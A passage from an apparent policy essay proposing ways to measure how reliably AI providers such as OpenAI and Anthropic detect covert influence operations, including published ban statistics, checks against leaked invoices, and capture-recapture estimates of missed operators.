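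Researchers could separate the two explanations by tracking a campaign's audience after a ban. A ChatGPT ban doesn't remove an operator's websites or followers. Fortune (2026) noted that the International Burke Institute's website was still online after OpenAI banned the accounts that promoted it. If early bans keep campaigns small, the audiences of surviving sites should stop growing once their operators lose access to the model. If those audiences were never growing, the ban probably made little difference to them.

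### Figures that would measure reliability

A provider could start by publishing, for influence operations alone, how many accounts its software flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many the company banned and how many bans it reversed. It could give these numbers as ranges to avoid helping operators. It should also report how every confirmed case began, including the unremarkable ones. Outsiders could then see whether finding seven of nine cases internally is normal or only reflects which cases Anthropic chose to publish. If the provider also gave the dates of the first relevant prompt, the first flag and the ban for each case, readers could quickly check a claim of early disruption.

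Missed operations are harder to count. Checking random accounts would be impractical, because if one account in 10,000 were covert, reviewers would have to read about half a million people's private conversations to find 50. It would be far better to start with operators whom others have exposed and check whether the provider's software had flagged them before that.

Politology's invoices for ChatGPT and Claude, which All Eyes on Wagner reported in July 2026, could provide a small test of this kind. If the invoices led Anthropic to ten accounts and its systems had flagged four of them before July, Anthropic could estimate its detection rate from cases it hadn't chosen itself. Ten accounts are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them would belong to one organisation, but each new leak or platform takedown could add more accounts.

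Two providers could also compare their findings to estimate how many operators both have missed. Suppose OpenAI has identified 20 operators, Anthropic has identified 15, and five appear on both lists. OpenAI has then found a third of Anthropic's operators. If it has also found a third of all operators, there are about 60 in total, and half of those are on neither list.

This method, which biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, works only if the two companies search independently. The estimate would have to exclude the Kenyan operator, because OpenAI told Anthropic where to look. Careless operators are also easier for both companies to catch, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. And the estimate would cover only operators who use both companies' models, so it would miss an agency that runs its own models.
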